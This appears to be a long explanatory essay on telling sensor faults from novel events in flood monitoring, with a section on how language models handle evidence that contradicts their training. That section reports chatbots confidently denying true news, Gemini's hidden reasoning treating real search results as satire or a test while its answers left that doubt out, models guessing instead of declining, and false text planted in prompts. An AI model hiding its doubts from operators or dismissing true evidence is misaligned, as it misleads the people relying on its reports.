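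Reweighting the past residuals can correct for this. To match a month with half its hours in storms, each stormy hour in the record counts five times and each calm hour about 0.56 times. The engineer then sets the width from the weighted residuals. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) states that this method requires correct weights and an unchanged relation between the inputs and the outcome. A new storm pattern can leave that relation unchanged, but a scoured river bed or a biased gauge alters it. Reweighting also can't account for ice if none has ever formed at the gauge, because the record has no residuals from icy hours.

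When conditions change gradually, engineers can give recent residuals more weight. This assumes that the recent past resembles the next hour, which is least true at the start of a sudden event. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that designers must choose such weights in advance from what they know about the shift. It proposes learning the weights from new inputs whose outcomes are still unknown, but this requires a few such inputs first.

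A test can detect a shift without measuring how much damage it has done. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied models affected by the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight supply-chain tasks, but their results had correlations of at most 0.19 with the loss of coverage. Across 16 tasks, a model's dependence on its most important input was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.85. If the same holds for rivers, a model that relies almost entirely on one upstream gauge deserves more suspicion than one that relies on several.

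### Running tests of exchangeability

Engineers can also test whether exchangeability still holds as readings arrive. The most common method treats the test as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the next conformal p-value will be small. After each reading, a simple rule multiplies the money by

1.5 − p

If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The average multiplier is then 1, so the gambler cannot expect a profit. The chance that the money *ever* reaches *c* units is at most 1/*c*, by a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939. A monitor that raises the alarm at 100 units therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

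A single p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by 1.49, and twelve in a row take it past 100. A bolder bet can multiply it by 5 for the same p-value and pass 100 in three, but it halves the money when the p-value is close to 1. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that such a test is suited to detecting a change in the whole stream rather than judging whether one reading is odd.

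*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines these bets with reweighting. In its main example, a hospital program predicts the risk of sepsis. If more young adults arrive, the program can reweight its past cases and continue, because the training data include many such patients. If the new patients are much older than any in the data, reweighting fails and the system raises an alarm. It also raises an alarm if a new microbe makes the disease more severe in children, because the relation between patients' characteristics and their risk has changed.

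To separate the last two cases, the system runs a second test on the inputs alone. If the alarm goes off but this test detects no change in the inputs, that suggests the relation between inputs and outcome has changed. In a river model with rainfall as its input, however, either an opened sluice or a biased river gauge would produce that result. An engineer can rule out unusual rain as the cause, but can't tell from these tests whether the river or the sensor has changed.

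These tests can also miss a change entirely, because changed data sometimes give uniform p-values, as exchangeable data always do. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a drastic change that leaves the p-values uniform, so no bet on them can profit. The example is artificial, and nobody knows how often similar changes occur in practice. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) proves that the existing methods of this family are suboptimal even for changes they can detect. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) points out that when a system keeps learning in service, the model under test produces the scores, so its own updates can break exchangeability even if the world has not changed.

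### Events that happen once

Calibration is a property of a group of claims. A landslide may dam a particular river only once in its recorded history, so nobody can check a 13% probability of that by counting how often it happens. The engineer has to group the event with similar cases, and can usually choose that group in several ways.

Suppose a region's records contain the following alarms for high water.

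| Group of past alarms | Number | Water really was high |
|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 2,000 | 20% |
| Alarms during heavy rain | 300 | 60% |
| Alarms from this make of gauge | 150 | 5% |

Now a gauge of this make raises an alarm during heavy rain, and no past alarm fits both descriptions. The records support 60%, 5% or 20%, depending on which group of past alarms the system uses. Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*. A narrower group is more relevant but contains fewer cases, and a group of alarms identical to this one in every respect contains only this one.

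In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that all the main interpretations of probability, including probability as degree of belief, face versions of this problem, although many people think it affects only those who define probability as frequency. A Bayesian engineer, for example, faces it when deciding which other valleys to use for the prior probability of a landslide.

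When a monitor makes many predictions, engineers can partly solve this problem by requiring it to be calibrated within many overlapping groups at once. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues named this standard *multicalibration* in 2018. If two monitors still disagree about hundreds of alarms, those alarms form a new group. Once their causes are known, engineers can see which monitor was wrong about the group on average and correct it, but this doesn't help with a dispute about one alarm.

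The best check on a one-off claim may be to pool it with other one-off claims. A company that monitors 500 rivers could collect every case in which a reading exceeded the record and the system gave a 20% probability that the water was really high. If the water was high in about one in five of those cases, the method has a good record in unprecedented situations, even though one involved a landslide and another a burst dam. The company still has to choose which cases to pool, and to assume that the method's record with some kinds of surprise is evidence of how it will handle the next kind.

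A single outcome can be informative when the stated probabilities are extreme. If one monitor assigns an event a probability of one in a million, another assigns it one in ten, and the event happens, the evidence favours the second monitor by 100,000 to 1. If the probabilities had been 20% and 30%, the ratio would be only 1.5 to 1.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

When the records support both 5% and 60%, a monitor can report the whole range. Kyburg's approach does this, and it gave the river event a probability range of 14% to 94%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a range to the opinions of a committee whose members each hold one precise set of probabilities.

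A monitor that reports single numbers might report 50% because half of 1,000 similar alarms were faults, or because it has no information. The encyclopedia distinguishes the *balance* of evidence, which is even in both cases, from its *weight*, which is much greater in the first. The philosopher Mark Kaplan goes further and holds that adopting a precise number on thin evidence is a mistake, because the evidence doesn't justify that precision.

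In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example, many people treat known and unknown probabilities differently. The urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but also prefer betting on "not red" to betting on "not blue". If people simply want the better chance of winning, no single set of probabilities fits both choices, because red would have to be both more and less likely than blue. Giving blue a range of probabilities from 0 to 2/3 can accommodate both choices. But some experiments have found this pattern less common than people usually suppose, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people who show it may suspect whoever offers the bet of rigging it.

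Some neural networks now produce probability ranges directly. *Epistemic Deep Learning* develops one that assigns weight to sets of labels as well as to single labels. Suppose such a network gave 50% to "fault", 10% to "event" and 40% to "fault or event". The probability of a fault would be at least 50%, and could be as high as 90% if the entire 40% belonged to "fault".

One objection to probability ranges is that evidence can widen them, which philosophers call *dilation*. Suppose good records show that gauge A has a 50% probability of being faulty. Gauge B is independent of A and of an unknown make, so its probability of being faulty could be anything from 0 to 100%. A technician then reports that the gauges are either both faulty or both sound. A's probability is now the same as B's, so it too could be anything from 0 to 100%. A's range would widen just as much if the technician reported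 that exactly one gauge was faulty. The operator therefore knows before hearing the report that either answer will change the estimate for A from 50% to the full range of 0 to 100%.

In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele examine two ways to avoid dilation: changing the rule for updating, or excluding the sets of probabilities that lead to it. A defender could also accept dilation, since the report does link a well-understood gauge to one that nobody understands. That is a reasonable description of the evidence, but it means the operator is better off not making the call.

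Lyon (2017) discusses another objection, the inductive learning problem. If a range starts at 0 to 100%, ordinary evidence can't narrow it, because some committee members start so close to certainty that any given reading barely moves them. Narrower starting ranges avoid this. For the river event, suppose the bridge gauge also reads high and one fault in twenty affects both gauges. The range of 14% to 94% then becomes 75% to 99.7%. But the designer had to choose the two priors behind the original range, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000, and the evidence doesn't determine them any better than it would determine a single prior.

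Ranges can also leave a decision open. If the operator warns the public whenever the probability of high water exceeds 10%, a range of 14% to 94% calls for a warning, but a range of 5% to 60% includes values on both sides of the threshold. The philosopher Adam Elga argues that this kind of indecision can be irrational. Suppose one bet pays $15 if the river is high and loses $10 if it isn't, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Someone whose range is 10% to 80% could decline the bets one after the other, because each is unattractive at one end of the range, and miss that profit. Defenders of ranges answer that such a person can plan to take both bets, and that Elga's standard of rationality is too strict. For a flood service, a simple rule such as "warn if any probability in the range exceeds 10%" removes the indecision but causes more false alarms.

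Ranges are harder to score than single numbers. A report of 0 to 100% is never wrong, so a fair score has to penalise width. *Epistemic Deep Learning* proposes taking the distance between the reported range and the correct answer, then adding a measure of the range's width multiplied by a factor that the user chooses. Two users who choose different factors can rank the same two monitors in opposite orders.

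## Language models faced with evidence that contradicts their training

An engineer could give the river gauge's log, a camera picture and the morning's news to a *language model*, a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to continue the text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. What the network memorised in training corresponds to the monitor's model of the river, and the *prompt*, everything the network receives in a conversation, to the sensor. The training data end at a cutoff date, which can be more than a year before someone uses the chatbot, so a true statement about the present may contradict them.

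The possible explanations are the same as for the gauge. The prompt may be wrong, because somebody forged an article or a log contains a faulty reading. Something new may have happened since the training cutoff, or the memorised fact may have been wrong all along.

Researchers call a contradiction between the prompt and what a model memorised in training a context-memory conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this from two other kinds of contradiction. One is between documents in the same prompt, which are like two gauges with different readings. The other is within the memorised knowledge, and it appears when a chatbot gives different answers to two wordings of the same question.

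### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. TechCrunch reported that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it insisted the year was still 2024. Karpathy told it that the date was 17 November 2025 and showed it news articles, images and Google search results. By his account, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, it replied that he was trying to trick it and that real Wikipedia entries were AI-generated, and it pointed out tiny details in image thumbnails as "dead giveaways".

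Karpathy then realised that he had not switched on the chatbot's search tool. Once he did, it looked up the news, confirmed the headlines he had shown it and apologised.

The chatbot had diagnosed a sensor fault when its own model was out of date. More articles did not help because they all came from the same user, which exposed them to a common-cause failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chatbot starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the year is 2024, and that in 2024 only one user in 100 would present forged articles from 2025. The first article cuts the odds to 10 to 1. The next nine barely change them, because a user who forges one article will probably forge more. If a search tool would return false results from 2025 only once in 10,000 cases, a single search that returns results from 2025 then moves the odds to 1,000 to 1 for 2025.

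The starting odds were also indefensible. Every document in the training data dates from 2024 or earlier, so counting dates would give 2025 a probability of zero, which breaks Cromwell's rule. But developers need time to test and release a chatbot, so the public almost always uses it after its training cutoff. With starting odds of 20 to 1 in favour of a later year, the chatbot would have accepted the first article.

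Karpathy's story shows that a capable chatbot can fail in this way and that a search can end the failure, but it doesn't show how often chatbots fail this way. He suspected that he had an early version with a stale system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation), so the public version may have behaved differently. He also told the story because it was amusing, and people rarely publish conversations in which a chatbot accepts the date. Nobody repeated the conversation with search on and off, so it's unclear whether the search worked because its results were independent of the user or because the chatbot gives more weight to its tools than to people.

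Broader tests suggest that models other than Gemini also assume the current year is close to their training cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested which year language models assume it is, both by asking them directly and by checking which verb tense they use for dated events. After fine-tuning on examples of good answers, the models assumed a year within one year of their training cutoff on both tests. Asking a chatbot for its cutoff and adding a few months doesn't reliably correct the error, because *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that models may state a cutoff that is too early and also invent events from long after their training ended.

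### True events treated as errors or fiction

In April 2025, a user of an earlier model, Gemini 2.5, noticed that its displayed reasoning described dates in 2025 as "far in the future" and probably caused by a faulty clock on the user's computer. The user posted the exchange as *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*. When asked about the mistake, the chatbot apologised for a complete error but still described 3 April 2025 as about a year away.

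Search results did not always convince a model either. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) describes several questions a user asked Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it had described the search results as a sign of satire or an alternate reality. In another case, it called true results "almost certainly simulated" and took the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test.

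If a chatbot considers the possibility that its whole environment is simulated, no search result can count against that explanation, because a simulation could include false results too. The user reports that the final answers were nearly always reasonable. But an answer that leaves out such doubts misleads an operator about the system's confidence, even if it is right. The user chose these questions to show the problem, so they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

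On the morning in January 2026 when news broke that US forces had captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked four AI services why they had done so. According to passages quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and suggested that the user had been confused by sensational headlines or misinformation. The search service Perplexity also denied the capture. Marcus points out in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot got it right.

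The ChatGPT version in the test had a training cutoff of September 2024, so its training data would contain no record of a January 2026 raid whether or not the raid took place. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the missing record is not evidence either way. Prior doubt about dramatic claims could justify caution, but not a flat denial.

CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) attributes the errors to the automated process that decides when to search, rather than to old training data. When CJR asked ChatGPT the question two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly, although its developer was unlikely to have retrained it in that time. More reports were available by then, which weakens the comparison, but two services had answered correctly on the first morning, which suggests that search could already have found the news. Perplexity's spokesperson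 told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR explains that such a flag can lead to less computation and an answer from stale data. Such a filter resembles a monitor that discards extreme readings before examining them.

### Accepting false statements

Controlled experiments more often find the opposite failure. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, took 450 facts, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and wrote a one-sentence false version of each. For example, the sentence might name the wrong director for a film. Five language models then answered questions about those facts under different conditions:

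- The false sentence came just before the question.
- The model first answered without it, then saw the sentence as a new source that disagreed, and answered again.
- The instructions said to use the model's own knowledge because the document might contain errors. This test used 100 of the facts.

The table gives the share of answers that adopted the false statement.

| Language model | Sentence before the question | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
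|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

The instruction had a larger effect than anything else in the study. With it, the first three models went from near-total acceptance to near-total rejection. The last column slightly overstates their resistance. The paper's more detailed figures imply that the column omits answers scored as neither the false statement nor the memorised one, which made up about a third of Claude's answers and half of Gemini's.

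The first column may exaggerate how readily the models accept claims that contradict their training. If someone writes that David Nutter directed a film and then asks who directed it, "David Nutter" is a reasonable answer if the question is read as a test of reading comprehension. It was unclear from the prompt whether the question was about the sentence or the world.

Jeripity Venkata warns that a fluent false document would almost certainly override what a model knows about a famous film. GPT-5.5's results in the first condition fit this warning, as it adopted 98.7% of the false statements about the best-known subjects. After it had given its own answer, it adopted 71.0% of the false statements about those subjects and 94.6% of those about obscure ones.

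All the contradicting statements were meant to be false, so the experiment can't measure whether the models distinguish a false statement from a true correction. If a model accepts 98% of false statements and every true one, its acceptance multiplies the odds that a statement is true by only 1.02. A model that rejects nearly everything is just as uninformative. Karpathy's chatbot would have scored well in this experiment because it held to its memorised answer.

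### Failing in both directions

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found that the same language model could rely too heavily on the prompt in one task and on its memory in another. They first asked each model the same question in several wordings and kept only the answers that it gave consistently. They then showed the model a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder thrown out by an asteroid impact, a plausible contradiction might attribute them to Mars's gravity, and an absurd one might attribute them to a dance party.

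When instructed to rely only on memorised knowledge, GPT-5.2 was 89.2% accurate with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one. When instructed to rely only on the passage, it was about 31 percentage points less accurate with absurd passages than with agreeing ones.

The score that dropped to 33.7% measures how well the model could still report its own view after reading another, because the test counted the model's earlier answer as "correct". The questions came from collections in which more than one answer is acceptable, so the drop doesn't mean that the model accepted a falsehood in most cases. A monitor that couldn't report its own view after a conflicting reading would understate contradictions, as a posterior predictive check does.

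GPT-5.5 was far better at ignoring false text in Jeripity Venkata's test than GPT-5.2 was in Sun and colleagues' test. GPT-5.5 is a later model, but the tests also differed. Sun and colleagues used whole passages and required an explanation before a multiple-choice answer, while Jeripity Venkata used single sentences and warned the model that they might contain errors. An engineer can't assume that either figure predicts how a chatbot will treat gauge logs.

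Sun and colleagues also added explanations to some contradicting passages and repeated others until they were equally long. Repeating a passage increased the language models' reliance on it about as much as explaining it, or more. A repeated passage, like repeated readings from a jammed float, contains no new evidence. If an automatic log prints the same alarm every minute, a language model could rely on it more just because it is long.

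Irrelevant text in a prompt may also lead a language model to disregard a memorised answer. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which models did this in over 60% of cases when the prompt contained other text, even text unrelated to the question.

### Which facts resist correction

Earlier studies seemed to contradict each other. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues found that models ignored a contradicting passage about 47% of the time, while in 2024 Xie and colleagues found that models followed one about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the passages. Longpre's team replaced only one name in the text, so other details still fitted the original. Xie's team used fluent new passages without such clues. The explanation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata didn't test it directly, and the two studies also used different generations of models.

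Resistance also depends on the kind of fact. For the stable facts about creative works, models resisted more when the subject was popular, which is sensible if they saw the right answer often in training. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) examined facts that change or that people dispute, and found that changeability was the strongest and most consistent predictor that a model would not accept new information in the prompt, ahead of popularity. The correlation in the study behind this finding was only −0.27, so changeability explains a small part of the variation. But the direction is the opposite of what a user needs, because old training data are least reliable for facts that often change, such as the current year.

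Adjusting a single *attention head*, a small component that passes information between parts of a text, may not reliably steer a model towards either its memory or the prompt. Some researchers identified heads that seemed to favour one or the other, but *Memory vs. Context?* describes later work by Li and colleagues in which these heads switched roles when the degree of conflict between the two sources changed slightly.

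### Confidence and declining to answer

A chatbot can express confidence through a percentage, through its choice of words or by declining to answer, a form of *abstention*. In the cases above, the chatbots' wording was a poor guide. Both answered without qualification, but ChatGPT wrongly denied Maduro's capture, while Gemini correctly named the head of the Department of War even though its reasoning had called the evidence satire.

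Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience benchmark measures how often models answer wrongly when they could decline. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reports the results from November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the questions correctly, up from a previous best of 39%. In 88% of the remaining cases, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. That rate was 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, 48% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 51% for GPT-5.1.

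Of every 100 questions, Gemini 3 Pro therefore got about 53 right and 41 wrong, and declined 6. When it answered, it was right about 56% of the time. If a user treats each plain answer as a claim of 100% confidence, the Brier score is about 0.44. Attaching "56% confident" to every answer would lower it to about 0.25 without any new knowledge. This correction is crude because it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

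The benchmark's main score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, +13, because it answered more questions correctly than the other models, even though it rarely declined to answer. A model can therefore score high while guessing often.

The same arithmetic shows how a reward used in training could affect guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points and declining earns nothing. If the probability of being right is *p*, answering has a positive expected reward when

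p > k / (1 + k)

With no penalty for errors, guessing always improves the expected score. With a penalty of 1, as in the benchmark's score, guessing helps only when the model is more than 50% confident, and with a penalty of 9, only when it is more than 90% confident. For a flood monitor, the penalty *k* should reflect the damage from a wrong verdict relative to the burden of passing the case to a person.

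How firmly a model holds to an answer is another possible sign of confidence. Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Jin and colleagues that stronger models were more confident in their wrong memorised answers than in the text in front of them. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, by contrast, Llama 4 Maverick held less firmly to its wrong answers than to its right ones. After being reminded of its earlier answer and shown a false statement, it adopted the statement 57% of the time when its earlier answer had been right and 83% when it had been wrong. For the other four models, the difference was small and could have been due to chance. Holding to an answer was therefore weak evidence that the answer was right for Llama 4 Maverick, and almost no evidence for the others.

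### Language models reading sensor logs

These experiments used facts about films and general knowledge, which differ from readings in a gauge log. A film's director stays the same, but a river's level changes every hour, and the model may have memorised nothing about this river. Its prediction of 2.0 m may come from earlier lines in the same log, in which case the conflict would be as much between parts of the prompt as between the prompt and the model's memory.

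In *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) imagine an AI agent that monitors sensors for leaks during liquid hydrogen transfers, informs an operator and starts the ventilation. They propose two layers of protection. The first is a detector that flags inputs unlike the training data. The second displays the agent's internal workings so that the operator can judge whether the agent has adapted correctly or failed. They include the second layer because a flag alone doesn't show the consequences of an unfamiliar input.

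Their framework is conceptual and comes with no experiments. It assumes that the hardware works, so it does not cover the sensor faults that a leak monitor has to distinguish from leaks. The Gemini cases support showing operators a system's reasoning, because the reasoning included doubts that the answer left out. But an operator would also have read a confident argument that true news was satire, and would have needed another source to reject it.

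For detection alone, a residual test is a better starting point because it always gives the same result for the same reading and prediction. A language model's answer may change with the wording of the instructions. The film experiments suggest that if a prompt contains "level 6.0 m" and asks how high the river is, the model will probably answer 6.0 m. If the model is told to rely on what is normal for the river, it may answer 2.0 m. It may give either answer without weighing whether the sensor is faulty or the river is in flood.

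A language model could be more useful for material that the residual test can't use, such as a maintenance diary that mentions flushing the stilling well. Engineers could test the model on old cases with known causes, some with a false diary entry added and some with a true one removed. They would count how often its diagnosis changed for good reason, and compare that count with the count for a simple rule that searches the diary for words such as "flush" and "repair".

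### What a better response would contain

If the chatbot had no search tool, a good answer to the question about Maduro might have been: "My training data end in September 2024, so I can't tell whether this happened. It may be true, or the report may be wrong. Please check a current news source." This answer acknowledges the conflict, keeps both explanations open and asks the user for an independent check. A chatbot with a search tool should make that check itself before answering.

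Sun and colleagues tested part of this behaviour with a task that gave each language model two contradictory passages. The correct response was to recognise both answers and explain the contradiction. Scores ran from 0 to 100, with penalties for missing and wrong answers. When both passages were plausible, GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 and the much smaller OLMo2-13B scored 60.9, so greater general ability did not help in this task. The models did somewhat better when one passage was absurd, with GPT-5.2's score rising to 66.6.

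A good response should also give a probability for each explanation, but a chatbot can write "79% sensor fault" without calculating anything. An engineer should compute the probabilities separately with Bayes' rule or check whether the chatbot's percentages are well calibrated.

A second language model used as a check may share the first model's outdated facts if both were trained on similar text. It can also make errors by using knowledge from training when the task excludes it. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an older model, to grade answers by comparing them with a reference answer. In one case, the source passage recommended motor oil for toothache. The answer being graded repeated that advice and agreed with the reference, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous, even though the task was only to judge whether the answer matched the reference. Over 50 examples, GPT-4o's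 agreement with a human grader was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between two humans.

Prompts can change how much a model relies on its memory or on the evidence it is given. Jeripity Venkata suggests instructing models to verify claims from unverified sources against their own knowledge, but notes that nobody has tested how well this works against deliberate attacks. That instruction would also have made Karpathy's problem worse, because the chatbot's own knowledge needed correcting. Instructing a model to trust the prompt, however, helps an attacker who plants false text there. One reader of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wondered whether training against such attacks had caused Gemini's distrust of real news, which is possible but untested.

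Training may be able to teach a model more than a fixed preference for its memory or for the prompt. Jeripity Venkata describes work by Wu and colleagues (2025), who used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to train models to switch between policies for using memory and using the prompt. For a monitor, the reward would have to depend on whether the contradicting evidence was true. The training cases would need to include false readings and real floods, with some floods unlike any in the data. Otherwise, the model could earn the full reward by always trusting the gauge or always dismissing it.

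## What the system should tell the operator, and when

When a gauge is probably broken, the operator still has to decide whether to warn people downstream. That decision depends on the probabilities and on how much harm a false alarm or a missed warning would do. The monitor's report should give the operator the information needed to decide.

### The warning threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the water is really high. An operator who stays silent risks the cost of a missed flood, with probability *p*. An operator who warns risks the cost of a false alarm, with probability 1 − *p*. Warning has the lower expected cost when

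p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

which is the same as

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If the odds are 6 to 1 for a sensor fault over a novel event, the operator should warn when a miss would be more than six times as harmful as a false alarm. Including sluice releases raises the chance of high water to 21%, which lowers that threshold to about 3.8 times. A rule of warning whenever the chance exceeds 10% corresponds to a miss being nine times as harmful as a false alarm.

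The right action can therefore differ from the one that fits the most likely explanation. A monitor that reports only "sensor fault" correctly identifies the most likely cause but may still lead the operator to make the worse decision.

The cost of a miss is the damage a warning could have prevented, minus the cost of the warning. This may be much less than the damage the flood does. Suppose a warning costs £20,000 in closed roads and overtime whether or not the river is high, and prevents £400,000 of damage if it is. A miss then costs £380,000, and the threshold for warning is a 5% chance that the river is high. If the water will arrive in five minutes and there is time to prevent only £40,000 of damage, the threshold rises to 50%, and a 21% chance no longer justifies the warning.

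People who receive the same report can also have different thresholds. A campsite owner who can easily move a few tents should act at a lower probability than a town that would have to evacuate a hospital. A monitor that outputs only "alarm" or "no alarm" applies one threshold to everybody, and usually nobody outside the design team knows how it was chosen. Reporting the probability lets each recipient apply their own threshold.

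A low threshold also means that most warnings will be false. If operators always warned at 21%, about four in five warnings would be false. Any resulting loss of public trust should count as part of the harm of a false alarm, although it is hard to measure.

### Warning now or checking first

The operator can also wait for more evidence. Suppose the camera above the river takes ten minutes to return a usable picture. As before, it shows high water 95% of the time when the river is high and 2% of the time when it isn't.

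Warning at once has an expected benefit of 0.21 × £400,000 − £20,000, or £64,000. Waiting ten minutes and warning only if the camera shows high water avoids most false alarms, but the delay reduces the damage that a warning can prevent. If the preventable damage falls from £400,000 to £300,000, waiting has an expected benefit of about £56,000, so the operator should warn at once. If it falls only to £380,000, waiting has an expected benefit of about £72,000 and is the better choice. The two options are equal at about £340,000, so the operator should wait only if the delay reduces the preventable damage by less than about 15%.

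This is one reason to have more than one level of alert. Putting crews on standby is much less disruptive than an evacuation, so the threshold for a standby message is lower, and the operator can send it while the camera is still working.

### Chow's rule

A monitor can also decline to give a verdict and pass the case to a person. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, analysed this kind of abstention in papers of 1957 and 1970. If every wrong verdict costs the same and a correct one costs nothing, the system should abstain when

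probability of the likeliest explanation < 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error)

If asking a person is a fifth as bad as making an error, the system should ask when its confidence is below 80%. The river monitor puts the probability of a sensor fault at 79%, so it should refer the case to a person.

For a flood the two errors have very different costs, and the rule becomes a comparison of three numbers:

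- Warning costs (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm.
- Silence costs p × cost of a miss.
- Abstaining costs whatever it takes to ask a person.

Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to asking a person, 10 to a false alarm and 60 to a miss. Staying silent then has the lowest expected loss when the chance of high water is below 1.7%, and warning has the lowest when it is above 90%. The system should refer anything in between to a person. Without that option, the operator would warn at 14% or above.

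The wide middle band depends on the person answering quickly and correctly. At three in the morning, the duty officer may need half an hour to answer, and the river may be rising in the meantime. Suppose the delay adds 15 units of damage when the flood is real. At a 21% chance of flooding, the expected loss from asking is then about 4 units, against 8 for a warning and 13 for silence, so the monitor should still ask. If the delay adds 40 units, the expected loss from asking is more than 9, and the monitor should warn first, though it can also ask.

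The rule also assumes that the probabilities are right. The earlier classifier, which gave "flood risk" almost 100% when a broken gauge read 60 m, would not abstain. So a monitor also needs to abstain when the input lies outside anything its probabilities were tested on. It should tell the operator whether it abstained because the evidence was evenly balanced or because there was too little of it.

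### Stating the probability and the evidence separately

Two professions that report uncertain conclusions to decision-makers have written rules for this distinction. US intelligence analysts follow *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Climate scientists who write for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) follow a 2010 guidance note.

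In ICD 203, *likelihood* means the probability of an event, unlike in Bayes' rule. *Confidence* refers to the basis for the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the topic. Analysts express likelihood in one of seven bands, each with a fixed range. If they also give a confidence level, they must not put it in the same sentence as the likelihood. Someone reading "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" could easily take "high" and "unlikely" as ratings of the same thing.

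The IPCC also uses seven main likelihood terms, but its authors base confidence on two ratings. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among its sources as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels. They may state likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, or leave out the confidence level if it is high or very high, so "likely" on its own implies good evidence.

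The two systems give different meanings to the same words.

| Phrase | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance (IPCC: about as likely as not) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |

The river monitor's 13% probability of a novel event would be "very unlikely" in an intelligence report and "unlikely" in a climate report. The 21% chance of high water would be "unlikely" in both, although it is four times the threshold for a warning in the example with the £20,000 cost. An operator who reads "high water is unlikely" may reasonably stop reading. Words also hide differences between small probabilities. The ICD 203 scale runs only from 1% to 99%, but a flood monitor has to distinguish one in a hundred from one in a million. Software can calculate with numbers, so there is little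 reason to replace them with words.

#### Criticisms of the two systems

A paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), written in 2019, criticizes ICD 203 for never defining the confidence levels. Most intelligence agencies agreed to use high, moderate and low, but they did not agree on how to choose among them. All gave most weight to source quality, while some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Many products seemed to use "moderate" by default. Senior readers found the confidence statements confusing, and still did when agencies put likelihood and confidence in separate sentences after 2015.

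The paper's deeper objection is that the two measures are "separate but not separable", because the same factors matter for both. It gives an invented example: "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have low confidence in this judgment". The paper calls this nonsensical, since anyone with so little basis for the judgment shouldn't be almost certain.

A monitor can call a gauge almost certainly sound with very little evidence about that particular gauge. For example, it can do so when 99.95% of gauges of the same make are sound, even if nobody has inspected this one. The operator also needs to know how easily the estimate could change, which the monitor can calculate. Giving the range of probabilities that different reasonable priors would produce, or how the next check would change the estimate, is more useful than reporting "moderate confidence".

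The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an event with a probability of 5% is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and a reader who sees "unlikely" can't tell whether the author meant to rule out "very unlikely". In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures and criticised the panel's previous report for stating high confidence in some claims with little evidence. The IPCC's 2010 guidance asks authors to explain the basis for their confidence, but it still leaves the rating to their judgment.

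For a monitor, agreement is also weak evidence when it comes from models that learned from the same incomplete record.

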